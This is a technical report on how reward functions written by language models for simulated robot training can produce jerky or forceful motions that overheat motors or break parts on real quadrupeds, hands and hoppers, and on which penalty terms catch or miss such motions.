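# Robot motions that harm hardware when a language model writes the reward

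## How a simulated robot learns to move from a written reward

Many walking robots and robot hands learn to move in a simulator. Code called the reward function gives the simulated robot a number at every time step, and training adjusts the robot's controller to make the total as large as possible. For years engineers wrote that code by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write it, and in simulation the results often equal or beat the work of experts. When a physical robot tries the same motions, it sometimes falls on its face at the start line or shakes so hard that its electronics cut the power.

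### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning treats control as a long series of small decisions. At each time step the robot is in some state, meaning the positions and velocities of its joints and body plus whatever matters in its surroundings. The policy, a neural network, turns sensor readings into an action. Physics then carries the robot into its next state, and the reward function returns its number. In the notation of Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, training searches for the policy π with the largest expected total

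J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and E takes the average over the many runs that the policy can produce.

Training optimizes only the total reward. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) point out in *Walk These Ways*, a study of gaits for a four-legged robot, that a reward for walking on flat ground specifies how fast the body should travel but not how the legs should move or how high the torso should be. Many gaits therefore earn the same total, and training settles on one of them, which may be a poor choice for a real robot.

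A legged robot learning by trial and error falls over a lot, and Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that extensive trial and error can damage the robot. Most groups therefore train in simulation, running thousands of copies of the robot side by side. They usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and using that batch to improve the policy, keeping each change small.

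In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on one graphics card. Each copy took 24 steps between updates, which gave PPO 98,304 samples at a time, and 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes. At 50 decisions per second, a single robot would have to walk for about 34 days to collect that many samples. On flat ground, training took less than four minutes. When training takes minutes, it becomes practical to write a dozen reward functions and try them all.

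### From the policy's output to motor torque

On a typical quadruped the policy does not command force. Its output is a target angle for each joint, so a robot with three joints on each of four legs gets twelve numbers per decision. A simpler piece of software, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, then works out how hard each motor should turn:

torque = Kp × (target angle − angle) − Kd × joint speed

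Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres. The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second like a damper that resists fast movement. Kp and Kd are fixed gains, and Margolis and Agrawal used 20 for Kp and 0.5 for Kd.

Suppose a joint is at rest, 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) short of its target. The controller commands a torque of 20 × 0.3 = 6 newton-metres. Once the joint is moving at 4 radians per second towards a target 0.3 radians away, damping subtracts 2 and leaves 4. If the policy's next decision puts the target 0.3 radians behind the joint, the spring part becomes −6, damping still subtracts 2, and the commanded torque is −8. The motor then has to reverse direction and push twice as hard within a fiftieth of a second.

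Ha and colleagues note that the joint never reaches its target during the motion. The policy may update 50 times a second while the PD controller recomputes torque 1,000 times a second, and the target serves mainly to produce torque. A target far from the joint's current position therefore produces a large torque, whether or not the joint could reach it.

Two more quantities describe how rough a motion is. The action rate is the change in the policy's command from one time step to the next, ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, so computing it requires a good estimate of the joint's actual acceleration. Reward functions tend to use simpler substitutes, such as the second difference of the command, ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖, which Ha and colleagues list as "action smoothness". The second difference distinguishes steady movement from oscillation more clearly than the action rate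 does. If a target advances by a steady 0.1 radians per step, the action rate is 0.1 and the second difference is zero. If the target alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 radians, the action rate is 0.2 and the second difference is 0.4. Both measures describe the command, though, and the limb's actual motion also depends on load, contact and the motor.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Engineers write a shaped, or "dense", reward, which gives the robot partial credit for progress toward completing a task. A reward given only for completion seldom works, because a robot that starts out moving at random almost never completes the task and so has nothing to learn from.

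The ANYmal reward of Rudin and colleagues is a fair example. It is a weighted sum of nine terms, where each weight sets how much its term counts. The central term rewards matching a commanded velocity through the function exp(−error²/0.25), which gives 1 for a perfect match and about 0.37 for an error of half a metre per second. Several of the others are penalties, which subtract from the reward for undesired behaviour such as high torque or collisions. The weights range from 0.00002 for torque to 4 for up-and-down movement of the body, partly because squared torques are much larger numbers than squared body speeds.

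Researchers find those weights by trial and error. In the ANYmal experiments the policies always converged on a trot, but often with a dragging leg or an unreasonably high or low body. The team had to tune the weights until these artefacts went away before it had a policy fit for the physical robot. Margolis and Agrawal write that gaits learned from the task reward alone have not been shown to transfer to the real world. They also call the tuning tedious. Each attempt requires another round of training and deployment, and a new task means starting over.

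### Language models as authors of rewards

Three projects in 2023 handed this chore to a language model.

- Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 set the targets and weights for a fixed menu of reward terms, from which a real-time planner, with no reinforcement learning, worked out the motion.
- Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, let the model write free-form reward code from a plain description of the goal, and the resulting policies did about as well as those from expert rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.
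- Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code, trained policies on the rewards it wrote, returned the results to it for revision, and beat expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks.

The Eureka paper also cites a survey in which 92% of the responding reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal. These difficulties are a reason to have a language model write the reward. Later work includes *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

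In this report, a machine-written reward is any reward function whose code came from a language model. Eureka ranks these rewards by the task score (called fitness in the papers), a separate measure, chosen by people, of how well the finished policy performs. The reward itself guides the robot at every step of training. On Eureka's 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, the task score records only whether the robot succeeded.

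All 29 of those tasks ran in a simulator, Isaac Gym, so the 83% is weak evidence about hardware. The other two projects provide some encouraging but limited evidence from real machines. Xie and colleagues ran their policies on a Franka Panda arm, which picked up and stacked cubes after minor calibration and some added noise in training. A slow arm moving a cube is probably an easier case than a running quadruped, which hits the ground several times a second and has to hold up its own weight.

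### The Go1 and the LEAP hand

The fullest test of machine-written rewards on demanding hardware is *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), in which much the same group that developed Eureka extended the method from simulation to real robots. They added wording to the prompt that asks for steady, deployable motion. They also had the language model choose the settings for domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physics during training so that a policy tolerates errors in the simulator.

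The team used two robots, each costing less than 10,000 dollars. One, the Unitree Go1, is a small quadruped with twelve joints. Its policy takes as input the joint positions, joint velocities, direction of gravity, and a short history of past readings and actions. The simulation and low-level controller, including its gains, come from Margolis and Agrawal. The main task was to run forward at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track in the lab. The Go1 can go faster, but the team chose that speed as a compromise between difficulty and safety. In a later test, it had to balance on an inflated yoga ball.

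The other machine is the LEAP hand, a research hand with three fingers, a thumb and sixteen joints. According to *LEAP Hand* (2023), anyone can assemble one in four hours from about 2,000 dollars' worth of parts, an eighth of the price of its closest competitor. Its task was to turn a cube in the palm as many times as possible in 20 seconds. The policy has no camera and doesn't receive the cube's position. It gets the sixteen joint angles and their history, and returns sixteen target angles to a controller that runs at 20 hertz. A small mistake drops the cube, so policies on this task tend to do very well or very badly.

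Both robots had open simulators, with training code that other groups had already tried on the physical machines. The team therefore had human-designed rewards to compare against.

### Four ways a motion can go wrong

A policy that does well in the simulator can do worse on the robot. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define this sim-to-real gap as a subtraction:

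G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

Here ψ is any measure of performance, applied in the same way in simulation and on the physical robot. In DrEureka, one Go1 policy trained on a reward from a prompt without the safety wording averaged 1.83 metres per second in simulation and 0 on the physical robot, so the gap equalled its full simulated speed.

Small differences between the simulator and the robot can add up. Ha and colleagues mention motors that behave differently as they heat up, and soft feet that most simulators treat as rigid. Margolis and Agrawal measured a delay of around 20 milliseconds on their Go1 robot, the length of one policy step.

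The gap between simulation and hardware is a difference in performance, and a policy can fail on hardware without damaging it, for instance by slipping on a smoother floor than it trained on. Hardware-abusive motion, by contrast, overloads motors, gears or structure through high torque, rapid reversals, hard impacts or dragging. In principle, an abusive gait could transfer well to hardware and still wear the robot out over a month. It therefore helps to distinguish four outcomes that papers and videos often conflate.

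An unnatural look is weak evidence that a motion will harm the robot. The Go1 policy above looked unnatural in simulation, where it ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. Pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together, also looks odd, and in Margolis and Agrawal's simulations it took about 43 watts of mechanical power at 1 metre per second, against 24 for a trot. But when they ran it on a real Go1, the robot kept to the commanded gait.

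A motion may fail to transfer to the real robot. The dragging policy also failed in this way, and the robot fell on its face at the start line. One policy can therefore have two of the four outcomes. The fall alone does not show that any part was overloaded.

A motion may trip the robot's power protection fault, which on the Go1 automatically stops the motors when they draw too much power. In two of the DrEureka comparisons, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many set off this fault immediately. Ma and colleagues scored those trials as zero speed and zero distance. They described the motions as jerky from observation, without calculating jerk. These policies used the same reward function that worked well elsewhere in the study, but the language model had chosen a different range of physics for their training. The faults are therefore evidence about the training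 set-up as a whole and can't be blamed on the reward code alone.

Finally, a motion may damage the robot. Showing this takes a broken part, a measurement of wear or a repair record. A tripped fault is not enough, since the cut-off is meant to act before anything breaks. These sources contain mostly warnings about damage. The DrEureka prompt for the yoga-ball task includes an instruction to penalise "jittery or fast actions that may burn out the motors". Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet. It might pull on the edge of the door, although using the handle would be safer for both the furniture and the robot. Ha and colleagues note that large impacts can damage a gearbox, but they are describing an older design, with a torque sensor mounted behind high-ratio gears. Most recent quadrupeds use low-ratio drives that cope better with impacts, so that warning does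 not apply directly to a machine like the Go1.

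## Why violent motion pays in simulation and what it does to a real robot

Ma and colleagues note that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. One reason is that the best control for many tasks is full force in one direction and then full force in the other. The other is that the simulator leaves out most of the harm such control does to a physical robot, such as hot windings and cracked gears.

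### Why full force is often the best answer

Consider a single joint. Its motor can apply any torque u between −u_max and +u_max, and I is the joint's moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to spin up. Write V(q, ω) for the largest total reward the robot can still collect when the joint is at angle q and turning at speed ω. At every instant the best torque is the one that maximises

r(q, ω) + V_q × ω + V_ω × u / I

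Here r is the reward, and V_q and V_ω are the slopes of V, which measure how much more reward the robot could still collect if the angle or the speed were slightly larger. When the reward has no torque term, u appears only at the end of the expression, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on u. The expression is then a straight line in u, so it is highest at one of the torque limits. The best torque is +u_max when V_ω is positive and −u_max when it is negative. When V_ω is exactly zero, all torques are equally good. Control theorists call this bang-bang control because the command jumps between its extremes.

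Subtracting a penalty c × u² turns the line into a parabola that peaks at u = V_ω / (2cI), so small torques are best wherever a change of speed matters little.

Suppose the joint has to swing through 0.6 radians, starting and ending at rest, and that I is 0.05 kg·m², an assumed round figure for a small robot's leg. The fastest way is to accelerate at full torque for half the distance and brake at full torque for the rest. This takes 0.14 seconds with 6 newton-metres and 0.24 seconds with 2, so the harder swing is 1.7 times as fast. Heating in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so the harder swing also produces about five times as much heat, even though it is shorter. A task score that measures speed rewards the faster swing but doesn't count the extra heat.

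The Go1's policy outputs target angles instead of torques, but the PD controller's torque is linear in the target, so the same argument applies. Trained policies only approximate the optimum, but they still choose commands near the extremes often enough that Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, could solve simulated control tasks with policies that choose only between the two ends of each command's range.

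The same argument explains why robots tremble. Where V_ω is close to zero, a small change in joint speed reverses the best command. In a simulator with exact readings and no delay, the policy can switch at the right moment. On a real Go1, the command takes effect about one policy step late, when the joint may already have passed the switching point. The next command then pushes it back, and the joint chatters.

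A poorly chosen reward makes this worse. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot to do a front flip. When they rewarded the thigh's rotation speed, the policy snapped the knee back and forth between folded and fully straight. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the simulated robot never left the ground.

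### What the simulator leaves out

A real electric motor delivers less torque as it spins faster, because the spinning rotor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. Many training set-ups ignore this and allow full torque at any speed up to a fixed maximum. Kang and colleagues trained the flip with both the simple and the realistic limits. The policy trained with the simple limits completed the flip in its own simulation, but fell short of a full rotation when they applied the realistic limits. During take-off and while folding the leg in the air, it had relied on knee torques that the real motor cannot produce at those speeds.

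This error is more likely to spoil the motion than to damage the motor, because the physical limit caps the torque. A realistic motor model doesn't make the motion gentle. The policy trained with it still drove the knee motor close to the limit of what it could deliver.

Simulated actuators also tend to respond faster than real ones. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes drone policies that may cut total thrust from maximum to zero between consecutive time steps. A simulated drone can do this without immediate trouble, but a real one cannot and may become unstable if it tries.

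Arora and Ratha (2026) point out in *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* that a position controller can generate exceptionally high torque when a leg gets stuck. With a Kp of 20, a target one radian beyond a stuck joint's position commands 20 newton-metres for as long as the leg stays stuck. In simulation, this torque doesn't heat or bend anything.

Arora and Ratha add that a better motor model does not solve this alone. Some groups fit a small neural network to data from real motors, which makes the torques in simulation realistic, but nothing rewards the policy for keeping them low. Arora and Ratha add a reward for torques that are easy to predict, discussed later with other rewards built on motor dynamics. On a physical Unitree Go2, they measured improvements of 16.8% in torque efficiency, 18.6% in action rate and 12.8% in mechanical power over the same controller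 without this reward.

Other groups drop the PD controller and let the policy output torque directly. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, did this for the Unitree B1, a large quadruped whose motors can produce about 140 newton-metres in either direction. They multiply the policy's raw output by 30 to get newton-metres, which keeps torques small during early exploration. Only an output near 4.7 reaches the motor limit. The scaling does not slow a jump from +30 to −30 newton-metres, which they discourage with a separate penalty. Their results come only from simulation, so the effect of these commands on the B1's gearboxes is unknown.

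Most training simulators leave out heat, and adding it would not help much, because training optimizes over only a few seconds. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) measured how the Go2's motors warm up. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees once the temperature settles, which takes tens of minutes.

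Training also discounts later rewards. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, which multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. At 50 decisions per second, a penalty that arrives two seconds later counts for 37% of its value, and one that arrives a minute later counts for less than a trillionth. Gear wear builds up over days or months, so a penalty for it would count for even less.

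The standard gearbox model is also idealized, with a fixed ratio, no play between the teeth, and no load at which a tooth breaks. Real gears have a small gap between the teeth, called backlash. Each time the torque reverses, the teeth cross the gap and strike the other side, so a policy that reverses torque at every step makes the gears knock 50 times a second.

Ground contact is the hardest part to simulate. Ha and colleagues describe two approaches. Older simulators put springs and dampers between the foot and the floor. Unless the springs are very stiff, the foot sinks unrealistically far into the ground, but stiff springs require small time steps, which slow the simulation. Newer simulators treat both surfaces as rigid. The floor pushes back only while the foot touches it, and friction can resist sliding only up to a fixed fraction of that push.

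Neither model includes rubber that wears off or a carpet seam that catches a toe, so a simulated robot can drag a foot or rattle it against the floor with little consequence beyond the friction force. This could be why the dragging Go1 gait from DrEureka was fast in simulation.

Landings are also a problem because the reward adds up over time, while a gear breaks under peak load. On Kang and colleagues' hopper, much of the landing load reached the ankle motor within 10 milliseconds of contact, which is 0.5% of a two-second flip. A penalty over so few steps is small next to the reward for the whole motion, so they note that policies can still produce an occasional overload. They therefore ended the training episode with 50% probability whenever the load passed a critical threshold.

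### A trembling joint, worked through

The gains used in DrEureka, 20 for Kp and 0.5 for Kd, can be used to estimate what a jittery command does to a motor. An example is a stationary joint for which the policy's target flips at every step between 0.3 radians ahead of the joint and 0.3 radians behind it.

The policy does not output these angles directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023), a study on MIT's Mini-Cheetah, used the same two gains and multiplied the raw output by 0.25. A Chinese-language tutorial, *机器人强化学习入门笔记(五)* ("Introductory notes on robot reinforcement learning, part 5"), reproduces the settings of an open Go1 training environment, which has the same gains and the same factor:

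target angle = 0.25 × raw output + default angle

Raw outputs at the hips are scaled by a further factor of 0.5. Flipping the target by ±0.3 radians therefore takes a raw output of ±1.2 at the thigh and knee, and ±2.4 at the hip. Each decision lasts 20 milliseconds, or four simulator steps of 5 milliseconds.

The commanded torque alternates between 20 × 0.3 = 6 newton-metres in one direction and 6 in the other, a swing of 12 newton-metres every 20 milliseconds. The average torque is zero, but the average squared torque is 36, against 4 for a joint that steadily holds 2 newton-metres, so the trembling joint produces nine times as much heat in its motor windings.

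The joint barely moves. With the inertia assumed earlier, 0.05 kg·m², each 20-millisecond push changes the joint's speed by 2.4 radians per second, from −1.2 to +1.2, but the joint wobbles through only about 0.012 radians, or 0.7 degrees.

On the Go2, Ségas and colleagues measured 0.494 watts of winding heat per squared newton-metre at the hip and thigh. At that rate, holding 2 newton-metres produces about 2 watts of heat and the trembling produces about 18. The extra 16 watts would leave the motor roughly 30 degrees hotter once its temperature settles. The knee motors have extra gearing and need less current for the same joint torque, so there the trembling produces about 5 watts.

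If all twelve joints trembled like this, the motor windings alone would give off about 160 watts of heat. The Go2's electronics draw another 44 watts even when the motors are idle, so the robot would use more than 200 watts just trembling in place. The best policy in the same study used 142 watts to walk at 1 metre per second with a 5-kilogram load.

The estimate rests on several simplifications:

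- It treats the joint as still. Damping would change the torque by at most 0.6 newton-metres at the speeds above, or a tenth.
- It assumes that torque follows the command instantly. A real motor takes some time to reverse its current, which softens the flips and lowers the heat.
- It ignores the robot's weight. If the joint also has to hold 2 newton-metres, the torque alternates between 8 and −4, and the average square rises from 36 to 40.
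- It keeps the winding resistance constant. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a motor that is 60 degrees hotter turns nearly a quarter more power into heat at the same torque.
- It borrows the heat coefficient from the Go2, and the Go1's motors may differ.

None of these alters the order of magnitude, so the yoga-ball prompt's warning that jittery actions may burn out the motors has a sound physical basis, although there is no record of a motor burning out in DrEureka.

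### Overheating on real robots

The best measurements of heat come from Ségas and colleagues, who logged the temperatures of all twelve motors for about 48 hours on two Go2 robots. The robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. They commanded a learned policy to walk at 1 metre per second with 5 kilograms on the robot's back, and the robot shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. With a second policy, trained with a reward for keeping the hottest motors cool, the robot walked for 174 minutes until the battery ran out, with its hottest motor 14 °C below the limit. These are single runs, but the policy that overheated was tested in the cooler room, so the comparison, if anything, understates the difference.

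The 19-minute policy moved smoothly and could climb stairs, and its reward already penalized joint power and uneven power between joints. But it walked in a crouch, and a bent leg needs constant torque at the knee to hold the body up. It drew 244 watts, against 142 for the cooler policy. A smooth motion can therefore overload a motor too, and a check for jerkiness alone would pass this policy.

The manufacturer's controller lasted longer without a load, about two hours in a 27 °C room, but it also stopped because of heat, with charge left in the battery. The simulator also slightly underestimated heating under load. With 5 kilograms on the robot's back, the settling temperature that Ségas and colleagues calculated from the real gait was 4.6 degrees above the simulated one.

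Motor heat has limited other robots too. Ségas and colleagues cite a team that had to slow its quadruped in summer trials to keep the front-leg motors from overheating. They also mention a humanoid with liquid-cooled leg motors that ran a half-marathon in April 2026 faster than any person had. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), Qian, Wan and colleagues added a thermal model to the simulator and a penalty for overheating to the reward. Carrying 3 kilograms, their Unitree A1 then walked for 27 minutes, up from 7. But it kept a cautious posture even when its motors were cold, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs.

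Wan, Lin and colleagues warn in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) that sustained overheating may damage the hardware. In the measured runs above, however, the cut-off triggered first. Ten of the 21 runs on which Ségas and colleagues tested their thermal model ended in thermal shutdown.

Drones offer the clearest link between oscillating commands and heat. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) compared new policies with Neuroflight, an earlier learned flight controller. The new policies' motor commands peaked at around 130 hertz and Neuroflight's at 330, and the team had to cut the Neuroflight flights short because the motors overheated. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) reported that smoother commands reduced a real drone's power consumption by almost 80%, so most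 of the power had evidently gone into changing the speed of the propellers rather than keeping the drone in the air. Later drone papers, including *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) and *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025), name hardware failure as a possible result of oscillating commands.

### A broken gear

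Kang and colleagues' hopper completed one front flip on hardware. On the second attempt, the sun gear of an ankle actuator (the small central gear of its gearbox) fractured on landing, which ended the experiment. The reward penalized contact impulses to discourage hard landings, but this did not protect the gear because the ankle's linkage can redistribute an impact so that a smaller total force still puts a large load on one motor.

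They then added a penalty on the load that reaches the gearbox. The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak load on the gear fell from about 21 newton-metres to 17, and the robot completed eight flips without a failure.

This is good evidence that a learned motion broke a part, since the fracture happened on landing and the team estimated the load. It is weaker evidence of how much the new penalty helped. The results of the two policies differ by one broken gear, which may already have been weak from earlier tests. The peak fell by only a fifth, which could well be enough for a part near its breaking point, but a comparison of two flips with eight cannot establish that.

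Falls are a simpler way to break a robot. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small quadruped called Minitaur directly on hardware, and wrote that a fall caused by a poor policy will quickly damage it. They chose very low controller gains so that the legs would give way under load. Halving the proportional gain, Kp, halves the torque commanded for the same error in angle, but makes movement less precise.

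### Why breakage is seldom on record

Published cases of a learned policy breaking a robot are much rarer than cases of one failing to work. People wrote the rewards that led to the broken gear and the overheated motors. For machine-written rewards, the published cases are falls, failed runs and the power faults in DrEureka, where 15 of 16 policies in two comparisons moved dangerously.

Safeguards help explain why papers rarely report hardware damage. Power and thermal cut-offs stop the robot before the motor windings burn, and in the lab the DrEureka team kept the Go1 on a leash while it balanced on the ball. Teams may also mention a repair only when it matters to the result, as it did with the hopper's gear.

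The length of the tests matters at least as much. The fastest Go1 policy covered DrEureka's 5-metre track in less than three seconds. In that time, the 16 extra watts from the trembling joint would warm a Go2 motor by about a tenth of a degree. The LEAP hand's trials lasted 20 seconds, long enough for less than one degree of warming at that rate. Even the outdoor yoga-ball runs lasted only a little over four minutes, far less than the 19 minutes the loaded Go2 took to overheat.

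## What each penalty term catches and what it lets through

Engineers usually try to prevent violent motion by adding penalty terms to the reward. Each term penalizes one measurable sign of rough treatment, such as high torque or a sudden change of command, so a motion that is rough in some other way goes unpenalized. Training will also reinforce a penalized motion if its extra speed earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

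### A walking reward written by people

Ma and colleagues reproduce the reward that earlier researchers wrote for the Go1 and compare their own reward with it. The earlier reward has twelve terms, and the robot receives their sum at every time step. The last column below gives an example value of each term as a share of 0.02, the maximum reward per step for matching the commanded forward speed.

| Term | Reward per time step | Example | Share of 0.02 |
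|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | +0.02 × exp(−(v_x − target)² / 0.25) | perfect match | +100% |
| Turning speed | +0.01 × exp(−(ω_z − target)² / 0.25) | perfect match | +50% |
| Vertical speed | −0.04 × v_z² | 0.2 m/s | −8% |
| Roll and pitch speed | −0.001 × ‖ω_xy‖² | 1 rad/s | −5% |
| Body height | −0.6 × (height − target)² | 5 cm too low | −7.5% |
| Body tilt | −0.1 × ‖g_xy‖² | 10 degrees | −15% |
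| Collision | −0.02 if there is one | any collision | −100% |
| Joint limits | −0.2 × radians past the limit | 0.1 rad | −100% |
| Torque | −0.000002 × ‖τ‖² | 12 joints at 10 N·m | −12% |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000000005 × ‖q̈‖² | 12 joints at 120 rad/s² | −4% |
| Action rate | −0.0002 × ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | change of norm 1; of norm 5 | −1%; −25% |
| Time in the air | +0.02 × seconds, paid when a foot lands | 0.3 s | +30%, once per landing |

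Here v is the body's speed, ω its rate of rotation, τ the joint torques, q̈ the joint accelerations and a the policy's raw output. The tilt term uses g_xy, the horizontal part of the gravity direction measured from the body, which is zero when the body is level. ‖τ‖² is the sum of the twelve squared torques, so 12 joints at 10 newton-metres each give 1,200, and the penalty is 0.0024.

If one knee trembles like the joint in the previous section, its raw output changes by 2.4 at every step. The action-rate penalty is then 0.0002 × 2.4², or 5.8% of the maximum speed reward, and the torque and acceleration terms add about 0.4% each. The robot would recover this loss if the tremble let it eliminate a speed error of only 0.13 metres per second. The software halves a hip's output, so the same tremble there requires twice the change in raw output and incurs four times the action-rate penalty. If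 all twelve joints trembled, the penalties would be about 24% for each of the four hips and 6.5% for each of the other eight joints, or about 147% in total. The penalties therefore outweigh any possible speed reward when every joint shakes, but a small improvement in speed can offset them when only one knee does.

### Action rate, joint acceleration and "jerk"

The action-rate penalty, ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖², is the usual protection against commands that flip back and forth. It is zero whenever the command stays the same, however large the command is, so the stuck leg from the previous section can exert 20 newton-metres without incurring this penalty. A penalty on the second difference would also be zero for the stuck leg, and for a command that changes quickly at a steady rate.

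The joint-acceleration penalty, ‖q̈‖², measures the limb's actual motion, not the policy's commands, so it also covers jolts that come from the motor or the ground. But a leg doesn't accelerate when it is stuck or when the robot's weight holds it against the floor. A policy can therefore reverse the torque in a standing leg at every step, knocking the gear teeth together, and incur little acceleration penalty.

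Several papers also penalise "jerk", but they mean different things by it:

- *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains locomotion from human motion, uses the strict sense and penalises the rate of change of the foot's acceleration.
- Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, penalise the change in joint speed between steps, ‖q̇ₜ − q̇ₜ₋₁‖, which is joint acceleration multiplied by the time step.
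- *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises the change in contact force on each foot, to prevent "large motor backlash".
- Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, count the joints whose torque has changed sign since the last step.

The sign count responds most directly to gear knock, but it penalizes a reversal from +0.1 to −0.1 newton-metres as much as one from +20 to −20. Anyone who copies a "jerk" term by name may protect a different part of the robot than they intended.

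### Torque and power

The torque penalty, ‖τ‖², is proportional to the heat produced in the motor windings. It discourages crouching and pushing against obstacles, which the action-rate penalty does not. At the weight in the table, however, the penalty for holding 20 newton-metres in one thigh joint is 4% of the speed reward. Based on the Go2 heat measurements in the previous section, that joint's windings would give off nearly 200 watts, enough to trip the thermal cut-off within minutes.

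This term misses two other kinds of harm. Squaring the torque removes its sign, so alternating between +6 and −6 gets the same penalty as holding 6. The term also measures only the torque the motor applies. A landing loads the gears from the other side, so Kang and colleagues needed a separate penalty for gearbox load after their hopping robot broke a gear.

Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, so a power penalty misses a joint that holds a heavy load without moving. The Go2 policy that overheated after 19 minutes of crouched walking had trained with a power penalty. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) pairs its power penalty with the sum of squared torques, which it calls "stationary power", to cover stationary loads.

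Researchers also disagree about the sign. When a motor brakes a moving joint, torque and speed point in opposite directions and their product is negative. There are three common ways to handle this:

- **Signed power**, Σ τᵢq̇ᵢ, turns braking into a bonus. A motor that brakes with 5 newton-metres at 4 radians per second earns back 20 watts. The trembling joint speeds up and slows down by equal amounts, so its signed power averages zero.
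- **Absolute power**, Σ |τᵢq̇ᵢ|, charges for braking as well. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains* uses absolute values so that the policy can't earn reward from errors in the contact simulation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, use them because braking does not recharge the motor.
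- **Positive power** charges only for the work a motor puts in. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) chooses this because a humanoid's motors must absorb energy to steady its torso, and an absolute penalty would discourage that as much as it discourages waste.

For the trembling joint, absolute power is about 3.6 watts, compared with the 18 watts of winding heat estimated earlier. Any power penalty therefore accounts for only a small part of what trembling does to a motor.

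### Joint limits, collisions and feet

The joint-limit penalty grows with the distance past the limit, max(0, q_min − q) + max(0, q − q_max). It is zero for a joint that moves towards its limit at full speed and stops just short. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a Go1 whose joints kept reaching their limits for a single time step, and a penalty that lasts one step is easy to outweigh. They raised the penalty to 100 for each joint at or past its limit, against a weight of 5 for matching the commanded speed, and added a penalty of 10 for each joint that reached its speed limit.

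The collision penalty in the Go1 reward is a flat 0.02, so it penalizes a light brush as much as a hard blow. Designers can instead vary the penalty by body part. The stair-climbing reward deducts 8.0 when the body, head, hip or thigh touches something, but only 0.2 for the calf, where mild contact is acceptable. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added thigh and calf penalties after earlier policies scraped the calves along the ground when walking backwards.

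Collision penalties exempt feet because feet have to touch the ground, so a dragging foot needs its own term. The usual foot-slip penalty is the horizontal speed of each foot in contact with the ground. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains* counts a foot as in contact when the ground pushes up on it with at least 1 newton.

The Go1 reward in the table has no slip penalty, only a reward for time in the air. If each foot spends 0.3 seconds in the air once per 0.6-second stride, the four landings add 0.024 over 30 steps, or about 4% of the speed reward. A robot that dragged its feet would lose only that much. The dragging Go1 gait from DrEureka came from a machine-written reward that penalised changes of action but had no term for feet.

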